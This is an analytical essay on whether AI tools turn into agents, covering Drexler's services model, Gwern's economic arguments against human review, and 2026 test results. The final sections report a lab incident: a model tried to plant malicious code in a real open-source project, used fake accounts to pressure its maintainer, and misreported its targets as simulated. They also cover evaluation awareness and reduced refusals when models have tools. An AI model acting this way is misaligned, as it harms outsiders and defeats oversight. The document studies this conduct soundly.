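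A goal could also enter through whatever coordinates the services. Suppose the programme considers 100 candidates a month, of which 20 are unsafe, and can use either of two critics. The strict critic rejects 18 unsafe candidates and ten safe ones, so 72 go forward, two of them unsafe. The lenient critic rejects eight unsafe candidates and two safe ones, so 90 go forward, 12 of them unsafe. A coordinator rewarded for the number of candidates going forward will send its work to the lenient critic.

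Neither critic aims to let unsafe vaccines through, but the programme as a whole now has an incentive to do so. This incentive comes from choosing between systems by their results, as in the tests by Krueger and his co-authors.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, worried about a stronger version of the coordinator, which he called an overseer service. To combine other services for unfamiliar tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world. To carry out and monitor complex plans, it might need to work over very long periods. If training made it goal-directed, it could use all the other services to reach its goal. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about how well people can divide up such work.

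### Whether the work divides

Ngo summed up his objection as a dilemma between powerful services, which are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services, which are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He used his own essay as an example. He drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations, reading and general knowledge, that kept changing as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing.

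Ngo accepted that a general AI might contain modules, but he doubted that people could specify each module's job, or even understand it, without making the system much worse. He argued that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and a brain made of such services would be as dangerous as any other. He also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed those abilities, building them once, in one system, would be more efficient.

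Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision and language processing once built systems from separately designed parts. They later got better results by training one network on the whole task, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. Shah expected collections of services to come first because they need less computing power, and expected more integrated systems to replace them later.

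Drexler replied by email, and Shah published extracts. Drexler thought that a single agent looked simpler only because its workings were hidden, and that it would still have to do all the same jobs. Shah then separated two issues. He doubted that future systems would be modular and transparent, but he thought Drexler might well be right that an opaque, integrated system need not pursue long-term goals. Developers could train such a system for bounded tasks, and it might never search for plans beyond them.

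A commenter under Shah's summary imagined a design in between, in which a translator, a keyboard's autocorrect and several text classifiers all rely on one language service. Each could send its errors back to help train the shared service, improving it for all of them. Shah agreed that this was possible but thought the parts would become more integrated and harder to interpret. Developers could thus keep the outward division into services but lose much of the transparency that made it attractive.

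In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers that people already divide up enormous undertakings. No single person understands a whole Moon mission, yet planners, managers, engineers and inspectors complete one together. But every member of those teams has general common sense and can notice a problem that no one's job covers. The comparison therefore supports dividing work among general systems more than it supports building a separate narrow system for each task.

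Alexander had three other doubts. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past cases to learn from and seem to require general reasoning. Drexler agreed that some services would need general reasoning and the ability to learn quickly, but didn't think this would make them agents. Second, Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to train, because developers could let them learn in simulated worlds, much as evolution shaped people. Third, he asked whether thinking might require some agency, since a good thinker chooses what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to work on first.

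Drexler replied to the worry about training that a system can learn skills in an open-ended world and then use them on a bounded task, and that human-like skills need not bring human-like goals. Language models partly support this, since they learned a great deal about the world from text without acting in it. A strict separation between tools and agents has held up less well when systems choose what to read. A research assistant that decides what to search for does much better than one limited to the documents in its first prompt. It is an agent while it searches, though its task can still be bounded.

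### One model, many services

In early 2019, it was natural to read Drexler's report as predicting a separately trained system for almost every task. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this picture left out foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses.

Barnett explained the economics with made-up figures. Suppose training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task. Automating ten tasks then costs $10 trillion, and companies will work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable jobs. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Once somebody has paid for the general model, automation can spread quickly to almost every task.

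He still expected some specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. A company that only needs translation can compress a model until it does little else. But he thought only a few companies could afford to train the best general models, and that most important AI systems would derive from those models. He thought this would help safety, because a few developers are easier to control than thousands, but he also saw a danger that any problem in a base model could spread to services throughout the economy.

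Drexler accepted much of this when he looked back at his report in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a single agent would be more complicated to build, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also called some of the evidence "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of a dangerous agent.

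But Drexler also concluded, in support of his own view, that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can give a general model a narrow role with a prompt or a little extra training. By June 2025, he was arguing in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist was becoming one specialised role among others.

### Plans that people connect to actions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the comments under Shah's summary. Suppose somebody asks a bounded planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service stops when it has produced a plan, but its time limit doesn't prevent the plan from killing everyone or deceiving the people who might object. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry could remove that step, connect the planner to a program that executes plans, and give the program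 internet access.

Shah granted that the instrumental subgoals could reappear inside the plan, but he thought they would be easier to deal with there, because people could inspect the plan, use another service to check whether they would approve of it, or ask for a more cautious one. Drexler thought of an AGI agent as a system whose parts had all been trained toward one long-term goal. A planner connected to an executor wouldn't fit that definition, although it would fit Karnofsky's definition of an agent.

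Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, at first suggested that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give to software and would have people break it into smaller ones. After rereading the report, McCluskey concluded that Drexler allowed for services that could produce such broad plans, probably with access limited to senior decision-makers. The scheme's safety then depends on who controls the planner and whether they can stop others from building one.

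Drexler wrote that there was "no bright line" between services and agents, and that somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless others prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have used superhuman security and advice services to prepare for the danger. Dai asked when people would have time to prepare, since anyone who could assemble the services into an agent might do so at once. Shah agreed that this was an important point and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

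Competition could also remove people from the decisions Drexler wanted them to keep. He expected AI to take over where speed matters, as in parts of a battle, but thought leaders would keep strategic decisions, because they usually have time to think and a system that could make an excellent decision could offer them excellent options instead. Ngo replied that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one. The company might then join its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

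### Services that check each other

Drexler relied heavily on services with opposed jobs, some proposing plans and others competing to find the flaws. Together they could be more trustworthy than any one of them, just as an audit can be useful even if nobody fully trusts the auditor. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that collusion requires a shared improper goal, and that critics and competitors with different training and limited communication are unlikely to share one.

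However, services can fail together without colluding. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in 1,000. But if all three are copies of one model, and 8% of the flaws fall into a blind spot they inherited from it, all three will miss about 8% of the flaws, 80 times as many. Adding the second and third critics will then have reduced the share of missed flaws only from 10% to about 8%.

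Drexler's report used a version of this argument against AGI agents. If several agents shared the same knowledge and objectives, people couldn't rely on them to check one another independently. Services built on the same foundation model have the same weakness. A developer can reduce it by using critics from different companies, though their models may still have been trained on much of the same text. It also helps to give each critic different evidence and to test proposals in the laboratory, where measurements can reveal errors that the models share.

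Drexler recognised that combinations of stable services could also behave in unexpected ways. He thought developers would notice troublesome combinations and avoid them, and that this would be easier than containing a self-modifying agent that worked against its developers. That seems right for failures that show up quickly. The lenient critic in the vaccine programme would be harder to notice, because the programme's monthly figures would improve until the trials began.

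### How well the model fits AI in 2026

Drexler's separation of development from function describes current practice well. Companies train a model centrally, fix its weights, test it and run many copies. They then use what they learn from those copies to build a later version, with help from AI systems. This process is much closer to Drexler's account of recursive improvement than to a program rewriting itself.

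Fixed weights do not make the finished product as stable as Drexler suggested. Developers now often give a model a memory, which is a set of files and instructions that it can add to as it works. The weights stay the same, but the system as a whole can behave differently in its hundredth hour than in its first.

His picture of many roles has also held up, though one general model fills most of them. One copy translates a contract while another reviews code, each with its own instructions and permissions. Using a general model changes where the safety comes from. In Alexander's version of the future, the service that ran election campaigns couldn't design a rocket because it lacked the knowledge. The copy translating a contract today may have learned a good deal about rockets. Only its instructions, training and permissions keep it to its task, and a user or developer can change some of these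 in seconds.

Drexler's claim that agents would offer "no compelling value" is harder to judge, because by agents he meant systems that have open-ended goals and modify themselves. By that definition, a coding agent that fixes a fault and stops is still a service. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that most products called agentic organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. But customers clearly want systems that choose and carry out their own steps, as Gwern predicted, and many of these systems act without a person choosing between plans at each stage.

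The tasks have also become longer and broader. Translating the whole Bun software project, for example, was a large job, though it had a definite end point. Drexler's argument about bounded tasks still applies to jobs like this, but less strongly than to translating a page. A service with more time, money and access has more ways to benefit from acquiring resources or avoiding interruption before the job is done.

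## Whether tools turn into agents

Every design described so far depends on people using it as intended, but the owner of a harmless tool can decide to let it act. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would keep making this decision, for two reasons that don't require a tool to want anything. First, agents are worth more money, because having a person check each step is slow and expensive. Second, agents become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments.

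### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

The economic claim uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task spends a fraction p of its time on one step, and that step becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s gets, because the other steps take as long as before. Gwern applies the rule to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the trading speed.

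Suppose an AI system takes an hour to write a piece of software, and a person takes ten minutes to check it. The system then gets faster while the person doesn't.

| AI's working time | Total with the check | Total without it | Speed gained by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 36 seconds | 10.6 minutes | 36 seconds | 17.7 times |

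At first, dropping the check saves so little time that few companies would risk it. By the end, a company that drops it can finish almost 18 jobs while a competitor that keeps it finishes one. Gwern thought a company in this position might even accept an AI that did worse work, if it was fast or cheap enough.

The person may also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to several programs and won by choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including clicks on the wrong part of the screen. People who seldom overrule a program also lose the skill needed to notice its errors.

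Chess has a clear winner and takes place entirely inside a computer, so people may take longer to become a burden in other fields. Airlines, for example, have kept pilots in the cockpit for decades after autopilots took over much of the flying, though Gwern doubts that pilots still make flights safer on balance. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or even stop the move to agents, but argues that the economic pressure to make it will always be there.

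This pressure can also change a system while a person still makes the final choice. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that accounts for the later effects of recommendations. Gwern quotes the work's lead author, who called it YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still chose from a list of videos, so the recommender remained a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But it now selected suggestions for their consequences, which made it goal-directed. Gwern suspects the same of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, because Google presumably tests which changes increase its use.

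### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considered the claim about intelligence more important. Suppose engineers want to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a seal fails. If they fix all their tests in advance, they need about 1,000 seals, one for each degree. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 degrees, go to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten seals. For simple problems of this sort, choosing tests this way reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

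Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can select the relevant parts of an input and process hard questions for longer. A network trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns more from another cat than from another dog, so it benefits from being able to choose its training examples. Programs can also search for better network designs than people would write by hand.

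Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data somebody else collected. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could never learn from it what a good grip looks like. A robot can improve by trying its best guess, seeing what happens and trying again. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

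Gwern also offers a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose only to report, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile. The proof compares the best possible systems, so a particular agent could still be worse than a particular tool. Gwern admits that an agent's extra choices make it harder to build and can greatly increase the cost of training it.

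Many of the choices on Gwern's list also happen inside the computer. A translation program that selects which words of a sentence to focus on affects nothing outside itself, and a person can still read the translation before using it. Karnofsky's tool could have all of these abilities. It could even run the seal experiment by displaying "test at 500 degrees next" and waiting for an engineer. Ten such requests would be a small nuisance, but a system learning to operate a computer may need millions of attempts, and nobody could approve them one at a time. So when a system learns from the outside world, much of an agent's advantage in intelligence also comes from not having to wait for people.

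### Five lines of code

Gwern explains why somebody would turn a tool into an agent, and Tallinn had already pointed out how little work it would take. In 2011 emails that he and Karnofsky published, Tallinn called a powerful oracle inherently unstable even if it never tried to improve itself, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The master program could query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's code and install them. It could also query the oracle for data to send over the internet to change the world irreversibly. Tallinn thought that someone trying to take over the world with the oracle might accidentally destroy the world through a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question.

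A harmless master program might sort holiday photographs:

```
notes = "Goal: sort the photos in this folder by year."
while not finished(notes):
    step = model(notes + "What is the next command?")
    result = run(step)
    notes = notes + step + result
```

The model's first answer might be a command that lists the files. The fourth line runs that command, and the fifth adds the list to the notes, so the model can use it in its next answer. If a later command fails, the error message goes into the notes too, and the model can suggest something else. A programmer could turn the program back into a tool by changing the fourth line so that it displays the command and waits for a person to run it.

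Developers have built language-model agents this way since 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The versions from 2026 have better memory and can act on more things. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one that operates a desktop computer. The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the scaffold takes another screenshot.

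Developers now also train models for this kind of work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason privately before each reply or tool call (a request for the scaffold to do something). Both the training and OpenAI's products keep this reasoning in the record as the conversation continues. Models trained this way may need less help from the scaffold. Anthropic reports that its earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even when scaffolds gave them extra tools. Claude Fable 5 beat the game with a minimal scaffold that relied on vision alone. Without the loop, a model like this is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, even though its developers have trained it to act.

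A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan its owner could carry out with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing the owner has. For almost any goal, a very good plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this indirectly, by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

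A commenter objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would do just that. Armstrong replied that the tool could still suggest a plan to build an agent before it stopped. He conceded that the hard question was how far his simple example applied to real systems. In practice, developers have connected models to the world for commercial reasons, without a model suggesting it.

### Test scores with and without action

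Test results from 2026 can help check Gwern's claims, but only some compare a system that answers with one that acts. Others compare two scaffolds for a system that acts in both cases. In the table, the Claude models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: 2,500 hard questions | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% without tools | 64.7% with web search and code | Answering became acting |
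| GDP.pdf: 100 requests about real documents | Claude Fable 5 | 29.8% without tools | 87.6% with Python tools | Answering became acting, with a better scaffold |
| ARC-AGI-3: public puzzle games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% with the standard scaffold | 38.3% with better memory | Scaffold only |
| ARC-AGI-3: semi-private puzzle games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with the standard scaffold | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features | Scaffold only |
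| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects | Best agent at the time | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% in November 2026 | Models and scaffolds |

The exam comes closest to testing the claim about intelligence. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an account of Anthropic's test, the same model attempted the questions by reasoning alone and then with web search and code execution. Using these tools eliminated a little under a fifth of its errors. The testers blocked web pages known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on one. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives Anthropic's next generation a score of 59.0% without tools, which is still lower than the older model's score with them.

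These results modestly support Gwern's view. Mythos Preview scored almost nine-tenths as high without tools as it did with them. The version with tools could also use up to three million tokens, or pieces of text, so part of its advantage may have come from being able to reason for longer.

The gain on documents was much larger. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an internal scaffold raised the score from 29.8% to 72.7%, and that Python tools raised it to 87.6%. But running code on a copy of a document is a very limited action. It needn't change anything outside the model's workspace, and a person can read the answer before anyone relies on it. The result is a good reason to give a model a calculator and a programming language, but not much of a reason to let it act outside its workspace, for example by using a bank account.

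ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to compare answering with acting, because a system has to act to play. Each game puts the player in an unfamiliar world without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When OpenAI investigated the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the standard scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, almost tripled the score and cut output to about a sixth.

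ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found an even larger effect for the next model. At its "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with OpenAI's memory features. This supports Tallinn's point more than either of Gwern's claims. Changing the ordinary code around a model takes little effort and can turn an agent that fails into one that rarely does. A developer who tests a model in a poor scaffold could badly underestimate what others will get it to do.

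Astra was also good at choosing its own experiments. With the better memory, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. If Gwern's claim is right, we would expect an agent to learn efficiently from its own choices. But showing that making those choices helped would require comparing Astra with a similar model that learned the same games from someone else's moves.

### Agents at work

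The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Human judges compare each result with the work a client paid a professional to produce, and the index measures how often the agent's work is at least as good. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% in November.

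Some of the rise came from better scaffolds. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and access to over 30 professional programs. It also added a critic, a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for revision. No version of the test has a model merely advise a freelancer, so the index measures how quickly agents are improving but can't show whether an agent produces better or cheaper work than a professional with a good tool.

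The index also shows that checking the work still takes a lot of effort. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of the work by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. Judging the work properly requires opening the files in specialist software, which agents do poorly. At a success rate of 41.3%, a client who skipped the checks would get substandard work more than half the time. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI reached a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) after testing six models on the group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

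Companies are nevertheless selling AI models that people can delegate tasks to. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor. Improvements like these make a ten-minute check seem increasingly hard to justify.

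Data on what customers delegate is older and harder to interpret. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of messages and found that about 49% asked for information or advice and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, most often writing. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found much more delegation among businesses that connected Claude to their own software. It classed 77% of that use as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in Anthropic's chat app.

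The difference between the two groups fits Gwern's economic claim, since businesses that build a model into their software have the most to gain from leaving people out. But a model can produce something without acting on it. For example, someone who asks for a draft email usually reads it before sending it. The economic claim is mainly about how often a person checks the output before it has any effect, and neither study measured that.

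### Reasons to stop at oracles

Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) is a reply to Gwern. Byrnes assumed that somebody had already built a capable oracle that gave honest answers, and asked whether competition from agents would make it pointless. He argued that if the oracle were too weak, people could ask it how to build a stronger one or a safe agent, and then build it themselves.

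Byrnes also thought the argument from competition would count against any safe design. Any safe AI will probably be less effective at some things than a more reckless design. An agent that avoids large side effects, for example, has fewer options than one that doesn't. Society will therefore have to agree at some point not to build the more powerful and dangerous version, whichever safe design it prefers. Byrnes thought oracles were a good place to stop, because they could already provide most of the benefits people wanted from advanced AI.

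He gave two reasons why an agreement would be easier to keep at that point. A rogue employee could turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting a few safeguards, while turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. Inspectors could also check a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." A rule about how much impact an agent may have would be much vaguer.

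The argument about a rogue employee has become much less convincing. Byrnes admitted that the technical barrier might not exist, and the five-line program shows that it is low for a language model, particularly one already trained to act. The rule about screens is clearer, but it governs only the oracle. Another program can read the screen and carry out whatever appears there, so inspectors would also have to watch what people connect to the oracle. Commenters also objected that a person can remain formally in charge while approving everything without thought. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

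His point about coordination doesn't depend on those details. If Gwern is right about the pressure towards agents, that is a reason to expect an agreement to be difficult. But an agreement about agents wouldn't necessarily be easier to reach later, when they are more capable and more companies depend on them.

### Where advice is enough

Amdahl's law also implies that human review adds little delay when another step takes most of the time. Gwern describes a tool that predicts which chemicals might work as drugs and leaves doctors to run the trials. If a trial takes three years, two weeks of human review beforehand adds little more than 1% to the total. A better AI can't shorten the trial much, because patients' bodies take time to respond. So there will be little pressure to remove the reviewers, even if the predictions become instant.

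Advice is also enough when the user only wants an answer. A mathematician who asks for a proof can check it and doesn't need the system to do anything else. The same goes for someone who wants to understand a diagnosis or an old law. Advice can also be enough for rare decisions with large and permanent consequences, such as where to build a dam, because people have plenty of time to deliberate, although they may have trouble judging the advice.

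None of this helps with trading, defence against computer attacks, or the thousands of small steps of writing software, where each decision matters little on its own and delays do a lot of harm. The result is likely to vary by field, with tools surviving where events move slowly or mistakes are very harmful. However, a company may use the same model in all of these fields, so keeping people in charge of drug trials wouldn't prevent somebody else from running that model as an agent.

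### Keeping tools by law

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes to change the incentives. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes the danger as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He uses "Tool AI" for systems that do not combine all three and that people can still control. His definition is looser than Karnofsky's and could include a self-driving car, for example, because the car does only one job.

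He recommends hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through those companies and build some of the controls into the hardware. A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested something similar in 2019, but warned that it could leave a stockpile of chips that would make later progress very sudden. The limits would also need regular revision, since better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. A model that stays below the limit can still run in a loop, so the limits would restrict how powerful agents become but wouldn't stop tools from becoming agents.

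Aguirre's liability proposal responds more directly to Gwern's economic claim. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would pay even if they hadn't been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from strict liability. Suppose a reviewer costs $5 per job, and an agent without one does $100,000 of damage to outsiders once in every 10,000 jobs, or $10 per job on average. A company that doesn't pay for the damage saves $5 per job by dropping the reviewer, while one that does pay will keep any reviewer who prevents more than half of the damage.

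This works for accidents that courts can trace and companies can afford, but much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. So Aguirre also wants developers of the most dangerous systems to give extensive guarantees of safety before they build them. He thinks the main thing missing is political will. Governments would have to agree on limits while each suspects its rivals might gain a military advantage by ignoring them.

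In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face ranked systems by how much control people give up, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code on its own. They argued that the risks grow at each step, but they opposed only the last kind. Their position would allow many useful agents, as long as people kept some control over them. But coding agents already write and run their own code, so whether it would allow them depends on what counts as keeping control.

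*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) argues that machines lack the forethought and intention that real agency requires, and that people should describe AI as a tool and keep it firmly under human control. Margaryan worries that talking about AI as a colleague or a rival affects how people design and regulate it. That may be true, but a program that deletes a customer's files has acted in the sense that matters for safety, whether or not it intended anything. Calling the program a tool doesn't ensure that a person approves its commands before they run.

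### What would settle it

Researchers could test the economic claim by giving one model the same jobs under three arrangements. In the first, the model only advises and a skilled person does the work. In the second, the model acts, but a person approves every step that would be hard to undo. In the third, the model works alone and delivers the result. The projects in the Remote Labor Index would suit this test well because human judges already assess them against professional work. The researchers would need to record the full cost of each arrangement, including the cost of mistakes discovered months later.

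They would also have to repeat the comparison as models improve, because if Gwern's argument is right, the advantage of working alone will grow with each generation. If requiring approval at important steps remained the cheapest arrangement for some kinds of work after several generations, because it kept preventing expensive mistakes, that would be strong evidence against the claim for those kinds of work.

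Testing the claim about intelligence requires a different experiment, in which three copies of a model learn an unfamiliar subject with equal computing power and the same number of trials. The first copy chooses its own trials, the second learns from trials people planned in advance, and the third proposes trials but waits for a person to approve them. If Gwern's argument is right, the second copy will learn least. If the third learned as much as the first, the remaining advantage of agents would be speed, and liability laws can change how much speed is worth.

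## What present systems show about answering and acting

Part of the case for tools is the claim that answering is safer than acting. Experiments can partly check this, because developers now run the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. If the claim is right, the chatbot should do less harm. By late 2026 several research groups had compared the two, and the most detailed comparison followed a real security incident.

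### An attack that the model's own answers called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into computer systems. The agents had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

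In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted a code change and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

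In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting a malicious change. On a long task, a scaffold periodically replaces the old record with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers took a summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the change, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live internet and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.

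They then gave the model each edited summary and, in separate runs, either let it continue the exercise for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. In the continuations, a simulator with no internet access generated fictional results for the model's commands. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

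Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The result also depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did.

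The experiment shows that a model can give a sound judgement in one setting and, with the same weights, act against it in another. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have given sound advice or been safe as a tool. A question about harm tests a model's judgement, but people using a tool mostly ask for something else. A tester would have asked what to try next, and Järviniemi and colleagues did not ask that. A model that attacks when left alone might also recommend the attack when asked for advice.

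Some of Mythos 5's answers were plainly unreliable. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence it had seen didn't support this. A second model reviewed that evidence and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and favoured a link in only one.

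Järviniemi and colleagues also gave models a job that suits a tool, investigating whether the maintainer was real and reporting back. Mythos 5 reported every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually reported that the maintainer was real. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it's hard to say what answer would have been reasonable. But Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.

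### How common such attacks are

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer.

These rates are hard to generalise to real work. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models rarely attacked, but they also recognised the exercises as alignment tests much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those models had become safer or better at spotting a test. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it would attack more often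 where attacking was easier.

Outside such exercises, serious cases seem to be rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from its own tests and training. It found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and no others as severe. All four came from security exercises by a single partner, in which the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The search began by looking for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, so it could have missed cases without such signs. It also provides little evidence about milder misconduct.

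### Refusals in chat and in tool use

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, respond to the same harmful requests in chat and with software tools available. All eight refused less often when they had tools and an instruction to use them. Their refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%.

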